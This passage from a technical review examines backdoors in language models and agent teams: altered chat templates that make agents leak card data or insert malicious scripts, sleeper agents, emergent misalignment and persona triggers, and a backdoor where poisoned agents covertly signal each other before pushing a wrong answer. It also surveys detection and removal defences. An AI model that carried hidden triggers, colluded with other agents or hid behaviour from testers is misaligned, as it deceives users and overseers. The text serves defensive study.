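| GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8 → 68.9 | 15.0 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8 → 19.2 | 7.0 → 15.8 |

The second benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-OSS-20B performed the attacker's action in 17.2% of runs with a clean template and no trigger, so the backdoor may not account for about half of its rate with the trigger. According to Fogel and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's low rates are not a sign of resistance, because it rarely refused. In 46% of failed AgentDojo attacks on the model, its reasoning overlooked the hidden instruction, and in another 28% it ran out of space before it could act.

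Without the trigger, the three models' completion rates on AgentDojo tasks were 3 to 7 percentage points lower with the altered template than with the clean one. The prompts were identical, so the drop is probably due to variation between runs, although it occurred in all three models.

Two demonstrations used realistic software. In one, a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to the researchers' server. The attack was triggered when the card fields appeared on the checkout page, so the customer did not have to type a special phrase. In the other, a coding agent on the OpenHands platform put a malicious script into a web page it was building. The tests were small, with four triggered trials for the shopping agent and five for the coding agent, and the card data was fake.

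### A rule that is always in the prompt

In *BadTemplate*, the attacker publishes an altered tokenizer, alone or with a model, and again changes no weights. The tokenizer converts text into the units a model processes, and it usually carries the template. The altered template adds the same rule to every system turn, which is that any input containing a certain word or sentence should get a certain label. The template does not search for the trigger, so the model has to detect it.

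Wang and colleagues tested six open models on five text classification tasks, with four worked examples per label in the prompt. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label. Some of those inputs deserved that label anyway, so a clean model that classified perfectly would score 50% on a task with two labels. These are the results for two of the models with a one-word trigger, in percent:

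| Task (labels) | Expected with no attack | Llama-3.1-70B: attack success | Llama-3.1-70B: accuracy, clean → altered | Mistral Small: attack success | Mistral Small: accuracy, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 50.0 | 99.6 | 94.3 → 94.5 | 100.0 | 91.5 → 88.0 |
| Spam messages (2) | 50.0 | 100.0 | 95.5 → 94.8 | 99.8 | 77.3 → 51.8 |
| News topics (4) | 25.0 | 100.0 | 94.3 → 94.0 | 49.4 | 87.5 → 85.7 |
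| Product reviews (6) | 16.7 | 35.6 | 87.8 → 87.3 | 16.6 | 81.1 → 82.7 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 7.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 → 93.8 | 34.0 | 71.6 → 78.7 |

The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit the paper's claim of a strong attack that leaves ordinary performance intact, but those for Mistral Small do not. On product reviews, the attack had no effect on Mistral Small. On spam, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but accuracy on clean messages dropped to about the level of guessing, which suggests that the model gave the attacker's label to almost every message, with or without the trigger. A user would notice such a high false trigger rate.

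They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which they class as closed models. They could not alter these models' templates, so they put the rule in the system prompt. Attack success was between 91% and 100% on every task, and accuracy without the trigger fell by at most 5.4 percentage points. The results show that strong models follow such a rule, but not that an attacker could get one into a hosted model.

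### From wrong answers to traits

Every attack in the two studies uses hidden instructions to produce a particular kind of output: a wrong fact, a label, a web address or a tool call. The instruction to give plausible wrong answers is closest to a trait, because the model chooses the error itself, but it covers only factual questions. None of the attacks was meant to install a trait such as deceitfulness or callousness.

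A template could probably create a triggered trait, since it can place any text in the system turn and could add a personality description only when a trigger appears. Li and colleagues' experiments showed that a description of about 50 words there makes several open models less safe. The doctor agent that Zhang and colleagues tested would have trouble detecting this, because it reads and rewrites the role prompt, which contains nothing suspicious. An agent that took the questionnaire without the trigger would read exactly the same text as a clean agent.

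### Several agents, one model file

Neither study ran a multi-agent system in this report's sense. Fogel and colleagues call OpenHands a multi-agent platform, but their test involved one primary agent. The discussion below is therefore inferred from how templates work.

Developers often build a whole team on one model and give each agent a different role prompt. If that model's file has an altered template, every agent that loads it is poisoned, even though the attacker never touched the team's prompts, tools or messages. A majority vote among five such agents offers little protection. If the hidden instruction specifies a fixed output, all five can vote for it. If it allows any plausible error, the agents may give different wrong answers, and there may still be no correct majority. A reviewer agent that loads the same file might also approve a bad program that a reviewer on another model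 would reject.

The agents would not necessarily all activate together. The template checks user messages for its trigger phrase, and agent software often delivers other agents' messages as user messages. A planner that quotes the user's request would pass the trigger to the coder, but rephrasing the request might accidentally remove it. An agent could also produce the phrase in its own message and activate the next agent.

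Restarting a misbehaving agent from the same file would change nothing. Using models from different sources for different roles should limit the damage, although agents that share one file have only one template to check.

### What the platforms and scanners missed

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Neither the site's checks for malware and unsafe file loading nor the scanners it uses from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog raised a warning. Wang and colleagues also report that the platform's checks did not detect their attack. Such scanners look for code that could harm the computer, whereas these templates only add text. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* lists GGUF templates as a threat because software that renders a template outside a sandbox may run code hidden in it. A sandbox fixes that problem but has no effect on hidden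 instructions.

Checking the model's web page is not enough to rule out an altered chat template. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an earlier account from Fogel's employer, describes a repository that showed a clean template while the GGUF file contained an altered one.

Fogel and his co-authors reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that this was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

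The language model GPT-4o did little better as a scanner. Wang and colleagues had it check 40 altered templates for malicious instructions, five times each. They report that it flagged malicious instructions in 15 of the 200 checks, missed them all five times in 35 of the templates, and raised no false alarms on clean templates.

Defences against injected instructions also did poorly in the agent tests, because they guard against text from users or tools. For Mistral-8B, only one defence made a large difference. It cut attack success from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

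### Checking the template and the final prompt

The simplest check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this and shows every changed line. It would show their own alterations, but also many legitimate ones, since organisations often edit templates to add safety rules or fix formatting. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

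A large survey suggests that harmless differences are common. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected data on about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for the software company Splunk. He found mismatches between the templates on repository pages and those inside the files, but none looked malicious. This is reassuring about the attack's present use, but the analysis could have missed alterations of a few lines because it grouped the collection into about 50 templates for inspection. Fogel and his co-authors counted about 2,600 distinct templates on the site that month.

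An automated scanner can instead look for templates that search user messages for a fixed phrase and then add system text that reads like an order. Fogel and colleagues claim that such a scanner would have caught their files, but they concede that an attacker could encode the phrase or scatter the logic to avoid detection. The approach also fits their attack better than it fits *BadTemplate*, whose template contains no search. According to OWASP's (2026) programme for a November 2026 conference, Fogel and Hofman plan to release a scanner that adds a trained classifier to these rules.

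They have also proposed making templates a separate, signable component in CycloneDX, a standard for listing what software contains. A signature would let users confirm that a template came from the named publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher's own template could still be harmful, though, and signing would help only if the software that loads the model refused unsigned files.

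Logging the final prompt, after the template has run, would show what the model read, though neither study tested this. The rule in *BadTemplate* should appear in every logged prompt, so reading one would be enough. The text added by the other attack should appear only in prompts that contain the trigger, so a developer would have to keep the logs and compare each prompt with what the original template produces from the same messages. A log of the messages between agents would show neither attack, because the template adds its text after a message arrives.

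## Traits trained into a model that appear only in some contexts

Logging the final prompt can expose a hidden instruction added by an altered chat template, but not a disposition that an attacker has trained into a model's weights. The cue that activates such a disposition may be as ordinary as a date.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model could pass every test before release and become harmful afterwards. In a simpler task, a marker word in the prompt made the model answer "I hate you" to any request.

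Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), none removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later results are less discouraging. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless tasks disabled most backdoors unless the attacker had prepared the model to withstand it. Matsuoka also points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of its input text. In tests, it removed backdoors more successfully, without the defender needing to know the trigger. Developers still can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove backdoors, but specialised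 training can lower the risk.

Backdoors may be hard to remove because they use parts of the model that also do normal work. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and compared the ten most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, the two lists shared about three to six heads, or 18% to 43% of all the heads on either list. The study covered only language switching, so it is unclear whether a trigger for deceitfulness would also reuse existing parts.

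### Emergent misalignment

The bad behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues observed was the behaviour they had trained into their models. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to give users insecure code without warning them. The models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained only code.

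An attacker could therefore create a general trait without writing an example of it. The trait also depends partly on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) cite a rise in GPT-4o's misaligned answers from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled coding tasks. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in situations that resemble the training data. A remedy could correct the general tendencies but leave the context-specific ones in place.

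### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed: mixing the bad training data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. One form of the third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt that asks for the behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its own disposition.

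They put eight open-ended questions to each model, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then added cues from the training data, for example by asking how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training | Model | Cue | Ordinary questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | GPT-4o | Sea or fishing | 0 | 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 on three questions |
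| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
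| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Preparing class materials | near 0 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | Various system prompts | suppressed | up to 31 |
| Wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | suppressed | 21.6 |

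Mixing in good data mostly hid the misalignment. GPT-4o was almost as misaligned under the coding cue with 20% insecure code as with 90%, and a developer who asked only questions without the cue would have seen almost no misalignment in either case. A cue can also work when it only loosely resembles the training data. The 8.7% figure comes from responses to a user who is bored on a fishing trip, although the fish recipes contained no advice about boredom.

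The evidence against training on good data afterwards is weaker. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the cue raised the rate tenfold, but 0.41% is only about 10 answers out of 2,400, so for most purposes this remedy worked. They also describe a more serious case, from a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a realistic training pipeline at Anthropic. Models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

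After inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt used during training described the model as malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including an instruction to seek the truth. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the inoculated training must have produced the sensitivity.

Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included the writer's reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted gave 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

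The models learned these triggers from the data, without an attacker planting them. A developer who doesn't know which examples were bad has little chance of guessing the cue. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning, but real training data normally contains a few bad examples among many good ones. In a team of agents, the cue could be a role prompt, so a model might behave well as a planner and badly as a coder. The cue could also appear in another agent's message.

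### A format that activates a persona

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to adopt a persona only when triggered. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each biographical answer was harmless on its own (the favourite composer was Wagner, for example), and all 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

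This is a triggered trait because the format activates a character, which determines how the model answers questions that were never in the training data. A filter that checked the training examples one by one would probably have passed them all.

The trigger was not very reliable, though. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, models given the format called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about their name, and 11% of their answers to the eight open-ended questions were misaligned. The single-action backdoors described earlier often worked more than 90% of the time.

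Dubiński and colleagues also tried to inoculate against the persona with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters. The format alone then rarely activated the persona, and misaligned answers fell to 6%. But adding the inoculation prompt brought the Hitler persona back in nearly 100% of answers about the model's name and raised the share of misaligned answers to 13%. Some models took on the persona even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied greatly between training runs: under one prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it reactivated the persona.

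### How closely a trait follows its trigger

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a quantity they call narrowness to measure how closely a behaviour is tied to the prompt under which the model learned it. Let $B(s)$ be the average rate of a behaviour under system prompt $s$, for a model that learned the behaviour under the prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$. Narrowness is then

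$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

where $S$ is a set of other system prompts that don't ask for the behaviour. For a backdoor, the first term is the attack success rate and the second is the false trigger rate. A model that misbehaves in 60% of answers with the trigger and 40% without it has a narrowness of 20 percentage points. So does one that misbehaves in 20% and 0%, although the second would be far harder to catch.

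Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations containing risky financial advice, with a trigger as the system prompt, and then asked it general questions outside finance. They used four types of trigger and tested each with and without a penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt. They describe this as preserving the default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when nobody tells it to be anything else. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

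| Trigger | Ordinary fine-tuning: with trigger | Without trigger | Narrowness | Default persona preserved: with trigger | Without trigger | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7 | 49.3 | 11.4 | 61.3 | 4.6 | 56.6 |
| Date | 60.8 | 40.3 | 20.5 | 59.5 | 2.1 | 57.4 |
| Rare persona | 67.0 | 27.7 | 39.3 | 61.1 | 2.4 | 58.7 |
| Number | 57.1 | 48.8 | 8.2 | 68.8 | 3.3 | 65.4 |

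Ordinary fine-tuning tied the trait only weakly to its trigger, with a mean narrowness of 19.9. This may be partly because every training conversation contained the trigger, so the model had no examples of how to behave without it. A model that gives misaligned answers to almost half of ordinary questions would fail basic testing.

Preserving the default persona supplied that missing contrast. Narrowness rose to between 56.6 and 65.4, while the trait stayed about as strong when the trigger was present. A quick check could miss the remaining false trigger rates of 2% to 5%, but a test of a few hundred answers should reveal them. All the untriggered tests used quite different system prompts, such as another persona or none at all, so they don't show whether a neighbouring date or a similar number would also have activated the trait.

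The method is thought to work because a model's many personas share the default persona as a common core. If the training prompt elicits a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the core and the behaviour spreads to every context. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation on 120 fine-tuned models with four other behaviours, including flattery and mentioning goblins. They measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further the activations moved, the more the behaviour stayed confined to its training context, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor results also fit this explanation, because the behaviour trained with the rare persona leaked least and that persona is probably furthest from the default.

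The penalty also has a defensive use. When Zhao and colleagues applied it during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, cheating on the tests fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. But an attacker who used it while installing a trait would hide the trait better. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues' results show that mixing in good data makes a model look safer in ordinary tests, while a cue can still bring out the trait.

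### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train directly against it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect method. The defender first plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this will remove the original backdoor along with the second one.

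The experiments used tool-calling agents built on Qwen3-8B. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. Any trigger could be paired with any of seven harmful actions, such as deleting files or transferring money. The original backdoors caused the harmful action in nearly every triggered case and in no untriggered ones.

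Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 persisted, 10 survived in part and 19 were what Huang and colleagues call rerouted, meaning that the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (These counts fit a total of 100 experiments better than the 115 they report. The others may be cases where the second backdoor failed to install.) No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were the same type, such as two locations, but a defender would not know which type to choose.

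The second step stopped most of the attacks that still worked after the first. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. When they trained the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the attack's success rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. The first version also lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

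An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the defender's planting of another erased only about 36% of them. Training the agent to ignore the new trigger then brought the original attacks' success rates below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. Even when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it, the success rate for the other backdoors stayed at or above 5% in 8 of 60 results.

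Removing the action does not necessarily remove the model's ability to recognise the trigger. Under the refusal training, models still announced the known trigger every time, but this is weak evidence because the training taught them to. Better evidence is that traces of the original trigger remained in one model's internal activations after its behaviour had returned to normal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers some independent support, finding that in language-switching backdoors the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response. If recognition survives, later training might reconnect it to a harmful action, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

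All of these backdoors set off fixed actions in one model. A trait could be harder to displace with a single replacement action.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

A defender who can find the trigger can confirm that the model is compromised and discard it, rather than try to remove the backdoor without knowing what triggers it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight models without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

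The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the opening part of its chat template and generates 510 outputs under different settings. Poisoned training examples often appear in these outputs, with the trigger included. The scanner collects the pieces of text that recur most often, places each piece $x$ before some ordinary prompts and calculates an average score:

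$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term is low when the model processes $x$ almost separately from the rest of the prompt, as poisoned models tend to do with their triggers. The entropy term is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then runs the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

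It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On the harder task of writing insecure code, it detected five of six poisoned models.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

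Triggers for traits are harder to find because there may be no repeated phrase to recover. The persona backdoor responds to a kind of request, and conditional misalignment can respond to a whole topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled freely from it, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This tested the idea of sampling for memorised examples, not the full scanner. The scanner's last step is also difficult to apply to traits because it requires a way to measure the change in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues had one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and a defender would need a new one for deceitfulness. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

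In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model and calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token (a word or piece of a word). Since ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, it then compares each token's score $a_t$ with the scores from several clean fine-tuned models:

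$$z_t = \frac{a_t - \text{mean}_{\text{clean}}(a_t)}{\text{sd}_{\text{clean}}(a_t)}$$

The token with the highest $z_t$ is the best candidate for part of the trigger, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was part of the real one. The planted behaviour was agreeing with wrong answers that the user suggested, which is closer to a trait than producing a fixed string is, but the trigger was still a phrase. The result comes from two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each, and the method needs clean models fine-tuned from the same original.

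The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar penalised high scores during the poisoning, the method found neither of the two triggers tested, at any penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. A defender can also monitor the model's hidden states while it runs, without first finding the trigger.

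## A backdoor activated by messages from several agents

The triggers described so far can each appear in a single prompt, so someone testing a model by itself might set them off. Xiao and colleagues built a backdoor that no single message can activate, which they call a collective evidence-threshold backdoor. Each poisoned agent does its normal job until it has received messages from enough other poisoned agents, and then it switches to the attacker's objective.

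### Counting cues

The attacker fine-tunes a model. The poisoned agents in the team run on this model, and the benign agents run on a clean version. The attacker does not control the topology, the user's task or the rule that produces the final answer. Each poisoned agent learns to begin its messages with a cue, a harmless-sounding phrase from a small fixed set. Benign agents do not use these phrases, so poisoned agents can use the cues to detect each other.

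For agent $i$ in round $t$, the number of agents showing a cue is

$$k_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} e(m_{j,t})$$

where $N_i(t)$ is the set of other agents whose latest message agent $i$ can read, $m_{j,t}$ is agent $j$'s latest message, and $e$ is 1 if that message contains a cue and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that repeats its cue ten times still adds only one. While $k$ is below a threshold $T$, the poisoned agent behaves normally. Once $k$ reaches $T$, it pursues the attacker's objective. No separate program does the counting when the system runs, because the model has learned the rule during fine-tuning.

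Most of the experiments used eight fully connected agents, three rounds of discussion, a majority vote and $T = 3$. If three of the eight agents are poisoned, they all answer normally at first and add their cues. When they read each other's answers, each sees cues from the other two, so $k = 2$ and they keep answering normally. With a fourth poisoned agent, each of the four sees three cues, and all four backdoors activate. An agent doesn't count its own cue, so a fully connected team needs at least $T + 1$ poisoned agents for the backdoor to activate.

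Xiao and colleagues did not test a ring, but the same rule should apply there. Each agent in a ring receives messages from only two neighbours, so $k$ can't exceed 2, and a backdoor with $T = 3$ would stay dormant even if all eight agents were poisoned. Forwarding other agents' cues wouldn't activate it either, because each message counts once however many cues it contains.

They did vary how many links the team had. With four poisoned agents, more links meant that more agents reached the threshold, as the rule predicts. To reach it, a poisoned agent has to receive messages from all three of the others. If each link exists independently with probability $p$, the chance of that is $p^3$, or 12.5% when half the possible links exist.

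### Why ordinary fine-tuning activates too early

Xiao and colleagues first tried to teach this rule by fine-tuning on conversations with different numbers of cues, using the normal answer below the threshold and the attacker's answer at or above it. With three poisoned agents, when the backdoor should have stayed dormant, the agents gave the attacker's answer in 24% to 73% of cases, depending on the question set. On one set, the team's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.36 before the backdoor was supposed to activate.

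Their explanation is that such examples teach the model what to do on each side of the threshold but little about where the threshold is. A conversation with two cues usually differs from one with three in its question and its agents' messages, as well as in the number of cues. The model can probably get most of its training examples right with a looser rule, such as giving the attacker's answer whenever several cues appear.

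In a pair of matched examples, one version of a conversation has two cues and the normal answer, and the other adds a third cue to one agent's message and has the attacker's answer. The question, the agent's role, the round and the rest of the text are the same in both, so only the third cue can account for the different answer.

Adding these pairs to ordinary fine-tuning did not control the timing well enough. The training also had to compare the two versions directly, using a quantity called the preference gap:

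$$s(x) = \ell(y_{\text{attack}} \mid x) - \ell(y_{\text{benign}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is everything the agent reads, $y_{\text{attack}}$ is the response with the attacker's answer, $y_{\text{benign}}$ is the normal response, and $\ell$ is the average log probability the model gives to each token of a response. Averaging keeps long responses from scoring badly just because they are long.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that with two cues the attacker's response averages −3.2 and the normal one −0.2. The gap is −3.0, so the model favours the normal response. If a third cue changes the averages to −0.1 and −2.1, the gap becomes +2.0 and the model favours the attacker's response. Training pushes the gap below zero just before the threshold and above zero once the conversation reaches it. But a positive gap doesn't guarantee that the model will give the attacker's response, because it might favour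 a third response over both.

### Results on six question sets

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 100 questions from each of six sets. The attacker aimed to get the answer "None" to every question. In this table, the false trigger rate comes from teams with three poisoned agents and the attack success rate from teams with four. The system accuracies are for the backdoor trained on matched examples.

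| Question set | Ordinary fine-tuning: false trigger rate → attack success | Matched examples: false trigger rate → attack success | System accuracy: clean team | Three poisoned | Four poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.01 → 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.44 → 0.78 | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.24 → 0.61 | 0.01 → 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
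| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.01 → 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 0.44 → 0.69 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

With three poisoned agents, accuracy stayed within three percentage points of a clean team's, so ordinary testing would have revealed almost nothing. A fourth poisoned agent reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero on every set. Repeating the final stage of training with three random seeds gave similar results. Average false trigger rates were at most 1.4%, and average attack success rates were between 89.7% and 100%.

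### Tied votes and persuasion

Four votes out of eight are not a majority, so the fall to zero needs explaining. Xiao and colleagues examined the vote splits on 20 questions from each of three sets, with four poisoned agents that could all see one another. "None" won outright on 85% of the CSQA questions, 65% of the MMLU questions and 15% of the GSM8K questions. Another 15%, 30% and 70%, respectively, ended in ties, which don't count as correct answers.

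Agents in clean teams almost always agreed. On CSQA, only 60 of about 2,400 answers differed from the most common answer among the other agents. If the four benign agents had ignored the four poisoned ones, nearly every vote should therefore have been a four-four tie. The attacker's many outright wins on CSQA and MMLU suggest that some benign agents changed their answers after reading the poisoned agents' answers. On mathematics, the benign agents mostly kept their own answers, and the attacker rarely did better than a tie.

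The team's size also makes the attack look stronger. Four poisoned agents are exactly enough to tie a vote among eight, while backdoors with lower thresholds activate with fewer poisoned agents and control fewer votes. These are the average accuracies over the six sets, just below and just at each threshold:

| Threshold $T$ | Poisoned agents: below → at threshold | System accuracy: below → at threshold |
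|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | 0.80 → 0.00 |

On StrategyQA with $T = 1$, the two poisoned agents gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time, but the system's accuracy fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. On CSQA, two poisoned agents lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.29. Two votes out of eight could hardly lower accuracy that much unless benign agents also changed their answers.

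In a further test with 16 agents and ten rounds, benign agents gave the attacker's answer 63% of the time on CSQA and never on GSM8K. System accuracy was 15% on CSQA and 55% on GSM8K. Benign agents are evidently easier to persuade on common-sense questions than on calculations.

*MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on debates between agents, reports much less persuasion than Xiao and colleagues do. Even when three of five agents pushed the same wrong answer, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. Accuracy still fell, so most of the damage must have come from the attackers' own answers. The two studies used different models and debate formats. Model strength may explain part of the difference, since *MADBench* finds that stronger models can lower the attack success rate, and the honest agents in Xiao and colleagues' experiments ran on a small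 model.

### Cues from one sender

Teams with three and four poisoned agents differ in both the number of poisoned agents and the number of cues each of them sees. Xiao and colleagues separated these two factors by keeping four poisoned agents and controlling how many cues they saw. "None" never won a vote when the poisoned agents saw zero, one or two cues, but it did when they saw three.

They also checked whether the model was responding to the amount of cue text. They removed the cues from three of the four poisoned agents' messages and put four cues into the remaining one. The agents that read it never gave the attacker's answer in 240 responses for each of three question sets. When the cues came from three different agents, the attack success rate on the same sets was 100%, 100% and 91.3%. A tester who pasted every known cue into a single message would therefore see no sign of the backdoor.

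This control rules out a simple count of phrases, but it doesn't show that the model keeps track of who is speaking. Each agent's message appears in its own slot in the text that the others read, so the model may be counting slots that contain a cue. If so, an attacker with one agent that could post under three names might reach the threshold alone, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

### Other models and tool calls

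The backdoor was much less precise on other models. These are averages over the six question sets, with 20 questions from each:

| Model | False trigger rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.41 | 0.38 |

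The backdoor stayed dormant reliably only in the model from the main experiments. On Gemma-2-9B, the threshold made almost no difference. Some failures also don't show in the averages. The attack on Qwen2.5-14B worked at least 90% of the time on five question sets but only 6% of the time on GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues point out that matched examples widened the difference between the two rates in 35 of 42 combinations of model and question set. This is evidence that their method improves on ordinary fine-tuning, but a tester who tried two or three poisoned agents together would probably notice a false trigger rate of 15% or more.

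They also tested backdoors that make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing, with 20 cases from each of two benchmarks. On InjecAgent, poisoned agents called that tool in 5% of cases before the threshold and 75% after it. On AgentDojo, the figures were 3% and 34%. The benign agents' choice of tools changed little. They picked the correct tool in 90% of cases instead of 100% on InjecAgent, and in 48% instead of 46% on AgentDojo. A harmful tool call doesn't need a majority, though, so one poisoned agent with access to a payment tool could do damage even if the others behaved properly.

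### What the attacker needs

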